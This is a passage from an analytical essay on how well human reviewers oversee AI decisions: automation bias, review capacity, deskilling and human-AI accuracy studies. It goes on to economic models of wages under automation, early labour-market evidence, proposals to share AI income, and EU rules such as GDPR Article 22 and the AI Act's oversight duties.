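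This count treats every error as equally bad, but wrongly refusing someone a disability payment may do much more harm than paying someone who doesn't qualify. Somebody has to decide how harmful each kind of error is. Leaving aside the cost of staff, review is worthwhile in this example if each error it fixes is more than about four times as harmful as each one it creates (490/120).

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people accept wrong figures and reject correct ones. In the study, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors by hand. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Only 21% accepted a correct figure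 that looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular rule. Participants were therefore best at catching errors that another program could probably catch too.

Asking participants to correct each figure they rejected made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no consistent effect. The participants were online workers without specialist training, so an accountant would presumably have done better on the rules.

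### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

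The result depended on the kind of task. When participants chose among fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (*g* = 0.19). With only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people creating something can leave the routine parts to AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers. An editor choosing one manuscript from four hundred is doing a decision task by this classification, so the better result for creative tasks doesn't show that AI would improve her choice.

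Adding AI improved performance when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but adding people reduced it when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People classifying birds scored 81% working alone and 90% with the AI. People judging hotel reviews scored 55% working alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI's score without them. People who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

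Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53). Where AI was also tested alone (171 results), the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but these comparisons can't show that dividing the work was the cause. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

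Doctors show the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a newer trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but did not find that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

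These studies measure accuracy, not control. A doctor who wrongly overrules a more accurate AI makes the outcome worse, but she is still the one deciding. Her control is at risk indirectly, because a hospital that compares the accuracy scores has a reason to take away her power to overrule the AI.

In 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov said they won because they were better at working with their programs and comparing the programs' suggestions. For years, people cited this result as evidence that a person with a machine would beat a machine alone.

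Chess programs later improved until a human partner had little left to correct, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. Correspondence chess players may still use computers, and at the top level they now draw nearly all their games, which suggests that the human contribution rarely decides a game. Chess is an extreme case because its rules are exact and calculation matters so much. Its games also have clear results, so players could find out that they had stopped helping, while a loan officer working with AI may have no comparable way to tell.

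### Accepting bad advice

Reviewers who overturn too many of the machine's decisions still affect the outcome. Automation bias causes the opposite problem by leading reviewers to agree with the machine when they should not.

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The readings had no consequences for patients, and the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. These differences limit how far the results apply to hospitals, although so many errors might also have made the radiologists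 suspicious.

Reviewers can also be misled when the AI raises no alarm. In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Training may not prevent such mistakes. Forty-four physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's output contained planted errors. The study had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course reduced the effect.

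*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a pooled estimate from earlier medical studies that wrong automated advice raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

Some evidence suggests that the laboratory results exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. In the studies where experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers could not distinguish notes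 by physicians who had AI help from notes by those who did not. This is evidence against physicians copying the AI's output wholesale, though the notes would also look alike if the AI mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools but appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An expert with enough time and a personal stake in the result is therefore probably a better reviewer than someone rushing to clear a queue.

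Even a conscientious reviewer may miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for a tool among other objects. They missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If something similar happens when people review AI decisions, the 60% catch rate in the agency example would fall as the AI improved.

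### More work than people can read

Companies can keep human review in place while people do less and less of it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally checks before they are added. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

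The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fixed capacity for detailed review and approved much of the extra work without comment. They may have read some of it carefully before approving it, since good code needs no comment.

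The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, so quality did not visibly suffer. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or this measure may have missed growing problems, such as code that will be hard to maintain. Either way, people at the company knew less about the software they were releasing. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, so others may have changed less.

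*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI research projects on GitHub up to mid-2026, people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. Review fell most among "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, from about 50% to under 30%.

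*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that the people involved are often steering the agent rather than independently checking its code. A person who steers the agent has real influence, but she is partly reviewing her own instructions and may share the agent's misunderstanding.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking which code people no longer read. Managers who did this would at least choose where to give up approval, instead of losing it wherever reviewers ran out of time.

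### Reviewers who lose the skill

The best-known direct evidence that people may lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The centres introduced AI that points out possible growths, then used it in only some examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

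The comparison covers 1,443 examinations, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show whether any loss of skill would last. Patients may still gain overall, because in a randomised trial of 685 people the same type of AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable or wrong, because that is when a hospital most needs doctors who can work without it.

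If reviewers at the agency lost about a fifth of their ability to catch errors, as the Polish doctors may have, their catch rate would fall from 60% to 48%. Review would then reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than 9.4% of the time.

People who start out with AI may never acquire the skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Organisations could protect their reviewers' skills by having them decide some cases unaided, much as the US aviation regulator encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand. But this takes time, and a firm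 under pressure from competitors may cut it first.

### Review as an excuse

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human review can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and found that they assume people can provide it, while the evidence suggests that they can't. An agency that could never defend letting a faulty formula decide who gets benefits may be able to adopt it by having an official sign off on each case. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the formula can blame the official. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green as saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

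Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public could then approve or reject the plan before the agency went ahead.

Two American medical systems support his view, because people handling one case at a time could not see the systems' worst faults. Obermeyer and colleagues used records for 49,618 people to audit software that chose patients for extra care. The software used past spending to measure illness, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation, measuring illness directly raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Someone had made the important choice of what to measure long before a doctor saw a score.

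The other system is Epic's sepsis tool. In a study of 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor can dismiss a false alert, but she can't tell from her own patients how often the tool is wrong across a hospital or how many cases it misses.

Green's critique is weaker where officials deciding alone would do worse than the algorithm. Formulas have often predicted better than experts, as Meehl found, so blocking a mediocre one could leave people worse off. Green's proposal could allow for this if the agency had to compare the algorithm with its existing staff. He also wrote before language models became common in offices, but the later evidence doesn't suggest that people have become much better at overseeing machines.

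### Appeals, responsibility and rare disasters

The best defence of human review is that it is valuable for several reasons an error count leaves out. When software refuses someone a benefit, she may know a fact that isn't in the file, and an appeal lets her explain it to a person who can change the result. That matters to her even if the person is no more accurate than the software on average. Appeals also direct reviewers to the cases where they are most likely to find errors.

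Review can also make someone answerable for a decision. Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims against the National Health Service in England had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. A doctor who expects to explain her decision has a reason to think about the AI's advice before following it. But holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if she had the time and information to decide differently. In the agency example, the director who allowed five minutes a case probably had more influence over the errors than any of the 105 reviewers.

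Finally, a person may stop a rare disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. Preventing one nuclear war would outweigh any number of routine mistakes. At the agency, reviewing every case adds 370 errors a day. If one of its 10,000 daily decisions would be disastrous and reviewers had a 60% chance of stopping it, review would be worthwhile for a disaster at least as bad as about 620 ordinary errors (370/0.6 ≈ 617). But 60% is optimistic, because people are bad at noticing rare things, and Petrov already distrusted the warning system because it was new.

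Better design can also improve review. In the table, the original reviewers still catch 60% of errors and overturn 5% of correct decisions, but they see different cases or their objections are handled differently.

| Form of review | Wrong decisions left | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 |
| One person checks every case | 570 | 105 |
| One person checks every case, and a second must independently agree before anything changes | 153 | 111 |
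| People check only 500 cases that software flags as doubtful, which contain half the errors | 160 | 6 |
| People check only appeals, which come from half of those with a wrong decision and 2% of the rest | 150 | 4 |

Each improvement depends on an assumption that may fail. Two reviewers may both misunderstand a difficult case, and software may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. An appeals system can't help a job applicant who never learns that a program rejected her. Even so, reviewing fewer cases can work better than reviewing all of them, and it leaves reviewers time to examine each one properly.

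A Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women gives some evidence for this. AI software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest, whereas under the usual system two read every scan. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial did not test AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the software's results. It also did not measure deaths.

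Checking a sample of decisions takes skill. If the agency's reviewers checked a random sample with their usual accuracy, they would report that 6.1% of decisions were wrong when the true figure was 2%, because most of the decisions they marked as wrong would be correct. If the true rate then tripled to 6%, their reported rate would rise only to 8.3%, and the director might dismiss the change as noise. Spending half an hour on each of 400 cases would take 25 people and should give a more accurate figure. But the sample would have only a 4% chance of including the one disastrous decision in 10,000, so the agency would still need to limit what the system could do.

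The director also has to be able to act on the sample's results. If she no longer employs people who can decide the cases without AI, she may have to keep the system running even after learning that it has become unreliable.

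## Whether human judgement would keep its economic value

An agency whose staff can no longer decide cases without AI has little reason to pay them for their judgement. But people don't have to be better than AI to be worth hiring. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain by dividing the work even if one of them is better at everything, as long as each does the tasks for which it gives up the least other work.

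Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 50 reviews in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 2 reviews. The AI is far faster at both, but the person should still do reviews. The AI could make two designs in the time it takes to do one review, while she could make only half a design in the time she takes to do one. Each hour she spends reviewing therefore frees the AI to make four more designs.

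This shows what work she should do, but not how much she will earn. If an hour of the AI costs $1, it can do a review for $0.02. Nobody will pay her more than that for an equally good review, so at two reviews an hour she earns at most $0.04. For her to earn $20 an hour, an hour of AI time would have to cost $500. It might cost that much if demand for AI far exceeded the supply of chips and electricity. Trade is still worthwhile at $0.04 an hour, but she can live on her wage only while AI stays scarce.

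Duvenaud doubts that she would be paid even the four cents, because involving people may cost a firm more than their work adds. The AI could have done her two reviews in 2.4 minutes. If it spends longer than that sending her the designs, answering her questions and checking her work, the firm is better off without her even if she works for free. The reviewers in the agency example would not have been worth using even unpaid, because they added 370 errors a day.

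Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common comparison of people beside AI to ants beside people, small and weak but perhaps still worth trading with. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) that ants could do plenty of useful jobs for people, but nobody can talk to them. AI can talk to people, so on her account involving people might remain fairly easy. This probably depends on the work, since a person needs little explanation to check a finished design but a great deal to join a project that changes every few seconds.

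### Why wages could rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a whole economy instead of a single trade. It divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine would need for each. In the model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

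Automation then has two opposing effects on wages. Cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, because those tasks now limit output. But the people replaced by machines crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers how much each person adds to output. If *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, measured by the work each can do, labour stops being scarce once machines can do a fraction *K*/(*K* + *L*) of all tasks. From then on, a worker earns only what an equivalent machine earns.

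In one of their illustrations, there is ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks strongly complement one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). Their wage formula then gives these results.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage, where no automation = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 82% | 6.8 |
| 87% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks, then fall by 85% while some work still requires people. Investment can postpone the fall. With a hundred times as much capital as labour, wages reach their low point when machines can do 99% of tasks, instead of 91%. They describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

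Whether wages collapse or keep rising depends mainly on whether we assume a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is a limit, because the brain has finite capacity, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse however much people save. If there is a large enough supply of ever harder tasks, wages can rise forever. In a simulation where machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before that period ends. When it takes only five years, they collapse after about three. In a third simulation, AI takes over many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

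Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth, and other assumptions matter too. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even if harder tasks never run out. If AI speeds up research, productivity may grow so fast that wages rise again after a collapse. And if workers differ in the hardest task they can manage, a shrinking group at the top could earn more every year for their judgement, while everyone else's is worth no more than a machine's.

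### Wages tied to the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens in the long run if AI can do any kind of work, including physical and social work, with a finite amount of computing, and if the supply of computing grows without limit.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. It may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. Purely as illustrations, he suggests that bottleneck work could include energy, science and decision-making, and that supplementary work could include literature, design and the work of judges. If those examples are right, AI would take over much of the decision-making, while novelists and designers would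 keep their work because replacing them wouldn't be worth the computing power.

People would not get rich from their judgement. Restrepo shows that, across a whole economy, no wage can exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. Because the supply of computing keeps growing and the supply of people doesn't, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

This result describes the limit but doesn't say when it would be reached. In Restrepo's formula, labour's share of income can't exceed people's share of all the computing in the economy, brains included. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, eight billion brains have far more computing power than the computers, whose total would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match them. But AI may need much less computing than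 a brain to do the same job, and labour's share would then fall sooner. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make human brains a negligible share of the total.

He also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to produce. If employers outside the zone were paying them less than that output is worth, the move would raise the economy's total output. An economy that already uses everyone efficiently has no such gain left to make, so their wages must be at least as high as before. For example, the reviewer need not accept $0.04 an hour if she can earn $20 an hour making furniture for her neighbours.

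But she needs a workshop, timber and electricity to make furniture, and AI businesses may outbid her for all three, much as Moravec feared. Restrepo accepts that his argument does not hold when other resources are scarce. He expects the damage to be limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and because the combined total of wages and income from land would still rise. People who own no land, such as tenant farmers, might not share in that rise.

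The two models disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy without computing, and in the table above wages also end up where they started. Neither result rules out a steep fall from a peak, which people living through it would notice. Restrepo expects sudden losses if better software sets the pace of automation, since firms would adopt each application as soon as it worked. If the supply of computing sets the pace, he expects total wages to rise steadily and workers to have time to move to other work.

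Two models from autumn 2026 deal with what could keep wages up. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), workers' income near full automation depends on how fast the tasks that need people disappear, how much AI raises the value of human work in those that remain, and how productive the rest of the economy is. If the tasks disappear faster than AI raises the value of the remaining work, income can hold up only if the rest of the economy becomes productive enough to make up the difference. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a fixed stock of computing hardware keeps computing expensive only while demand keeps reaching the limit of what the hardware can process. An hour of AI work might therefore cost $500 during a shortage and much less afterwards, and the owners of the hardware would collect most of the $500.

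### Reasons the work might not run out

People have predicted the end of work many times, but new work has always appeared. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940.

Korinek and Suh reply that a new job usually rearranges old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what result she wants, writes a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People did all of those things before language models existed. If AI can do each of these tasks, it can do the new job as soon as the job exists. New jobs will therefore protect workers only if they include a task AI can't do, or can't do cheaply.

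One such step could be enough. Suppose that approving a building takes nine hours of drawing and calculation and one hour of inspection by a person. If AI does the first nine hours for almost nothing, the same staff can approve at most ten times as many buildings, even if they all become inspectors. Builders who want more will bid against one another for inspectors, whose pay could rise until an hour of inspection pays nearly as much as all ten hours used to. This is why the wage in the table rises at first. But the more inspectors earn, the more a company would gain from a machine that can inspect. The bottleneck lasts only if nobody can build such a machine or people won't accept its approval.

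People may still want a human to do some jobs that machines could do. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for humans for this reason "nostalgic jobs", and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages in their model keep growing even after machines can do all work. They also give two reasons the preference might not last. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human judges, it would be hard to justify sending defendants to humans, who would make more mistakes. And if robot priests became indistinguishable from human ones, worshippers might not know which they had.

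Restrepo doubts that the human touch is worth much when AI has enough computing power. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch, and few parents would. But people watch football for more than the best possible ball control, and crowds still watch people play chess although no human can beat the best programs. Creative work falls somewhere between medicine and these games. In Porter and Machery's study, readers rated poems lower when told that they came from AI, but couldn't identify the AI poems on their own. To benefit from that preference, human poets would need labels that readers could trust.

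Even a modest preference for human work could keep labour's share of income well above zero. Suppose everyone devotes 20% of their spending to things that only a person can supply, and this is the only paid work left. Workers spend all they earn, while owners of capital spend half their income and reinvest the rest. The labour share *s* then equals 0.2 × (*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*)), which makes it about 11%. The share stays the same however cheap computing becomes, because buyers won't accept a machine as a substitute. But it is much lower than today's share of around 60%, and a few famous performers might earn most of it.

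The stability of the labour share is evidence for the optimists. If it has stayed around 60% for over a century, as Kulveit and colleagues report, it held steady through the spread of electricity, cars and computers. However, *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official US figures in which the share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. At that rate it would take about two more centuries to reach zero, so the decline alone is weak evidence that people are becoming obsolete.

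A fall in labour's share of income need not make workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that more automation in the United States would lower the labour share but raise average wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. In that model, the labour share falls if AI and workers are fairly good substitutes, but wages fall only if they are much closer substitutes. Between those two thresholds, workers receive a smaller share of a larger total income.

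### What the labour market shows so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

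Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff, in occupations where people use it to help with their own work.

In their August summary, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on knowledge from practice. This would suggest that AI is reducing the value of what people can look up and raising the value of judgement.

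Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in their payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for rising unemployment among young graduates. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent college graduates at 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019. The bank's *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) estimates that remote work explains 64% of the recent increase among young graduates. Managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, so they prefer people who already know the job. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), unemployment among young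 graduates in jobs that people can do remotely rose by about one percentage point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, while it fell slightly for older workers in the same fields. In jobs that people do in person, such as nursing, hardly any gap emerged between younger and older workers.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, compared AI and remote work as explanations for the fall in junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be ones people can do from home. When the researchers estimated the two effects separately, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect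 shrank sharply, often so much that they could not distinguish it from zero.

The timing of the fall in junior hiring also counts against AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that it began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

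However, the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured remains when they account for remote work, and it kept widening until June 2026. The New York Fed's comparison ends in 2024 and Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so both largely miss the period in which coding agents became common. The effects of remote work and AI could also be connected. Forked Lightning argues that remote work put routine office tasks into a digital form that a machine could read. A firm that had learned to send such tasks to people working at home could later send them to an AI system.

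Other recent figures are mixed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that 42% of recent American graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026. But it cites a spring survey in which employers planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026, after an autumn survey had pointed to a 2.4% fall. It quotes the European Central Bank's view that existing evidence "does not yet allow this pattern to be attributed" to either AI or remote work specifically.

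Knowing the cause would still not settle whether human judgement will keep its value. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are highest shortly before they collapse, so rising pay for experienced workers in 2026 is consistent with both permanent prosperity and a coming fall. The drop in jobs for 23-year-olds is even weaker evidence about whether AI will one day do the work of a 50-year-old.

The figures could also become harder to interpret. Firms that hire few beginners now will have few experienced people in fifteen years. Those few might be very well paid because trained judgement had become scarce, even if demand for it had fallen.

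### From income to influence

In the models, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, so workers could buy more even as the economy came to depend on them less. In Restrepo's long-run economy, total output is the sum of what computers produce and what people produce. If the labour share were 1% and half of all workers went on strike, output would fall by 0.5%. Today, he writes, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working. Workers in his future economy might therefore earn more than they do now but have almost no bargaining power.

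Restrepo suggests two ways to share the income that would go to owners of computing. A government could tax it and pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource, like land, and distribute the returns. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies bill their customers. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe $0.10 on each $1 of tokens sold to a final user. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

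Such payments could replace the income from wages, but it is less clear that they could replace the power workers get from their jobs. Irwin and colleagues draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology brings broad prosperity only if it makes workers more productive and they have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Between about 1790 and 1830, British output per worker grew rapidly while real wages stagnated, and hand-weavers who lost their work to power looms had little recourse. People living on payments from a token tax would have even less power, because they would have no work to withhold. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, while they still have reasons to look after their citizens.

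Such a payment can be cut, as happened in Alaska. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. At the next election for governor, voters chose Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has mostly kept it below the amount set by the old formula. Voting gave Alaskans some protection, though not enough to get back what they had lost. For most of them, the dividend also supplemented a wage.

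While people still have jobs, a public payment can increase their bargaining power. A worker with a guaranteed income can turn down a bad job or stay on strike longer, as she could with money from a union's strike fund. The same payment gives her less bargaining power once employers no longer need her, because they lose nothing when she refuses their terms.

Treating computing as a public resource might preserve more of that power if citizens received a legal right to a share of the computing itself, rather than a cheque. They could use their share or refuse to rent it to companies that needed it. But millions of small holders would have to organise before a refusal had any effect, as workers do before a strike, and they would depend on the state to enforce their right against companies with far more money.

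## What regulation changes

Citizens with a legal right to computing would need courts and officials to enforce it against companies. The rules that already limit what AI may decide need the same enforcement. Few important decisions are wholly unregulated. A bank that lets software refuse loans still has to obey discrimination law, and an employer that lets software choose whom to dismiss can still lose in court. Most such laws govern the result of a decision, whether a person or software made it. A smaller number require a person to make the decision, or at least to be accountable for it.

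### Decisions reserved for people

The broadest of these rules is Article 22 of the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if another law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. An online lender can therefore often let software refuse loans, as long as applicants can take a refusal to a member of staff.

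Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to exempt a bank officer who signs off on an automated decision without reading the file. The EU's highest court closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Britain has replaced Article 22 with rules that allow more automation but define it more carefully. *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a copy of the new text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Courts will have to decide how much involvement is meaningful.

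In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a lender could treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would have widened the exception considerably, since a person could make almost any loan decision. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) called the change the proposal's most useful clarification of the article, but regretted that the Council, which represents the member states, had moved it to a non-binding explanatory passage in a May draft. The digital rights group EDRi, by contrast, had welcomed signs in an earlier draft that the Council would leave the article's structure alone, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the wider reform on 21 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). According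 to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the original Article 22 still applies.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

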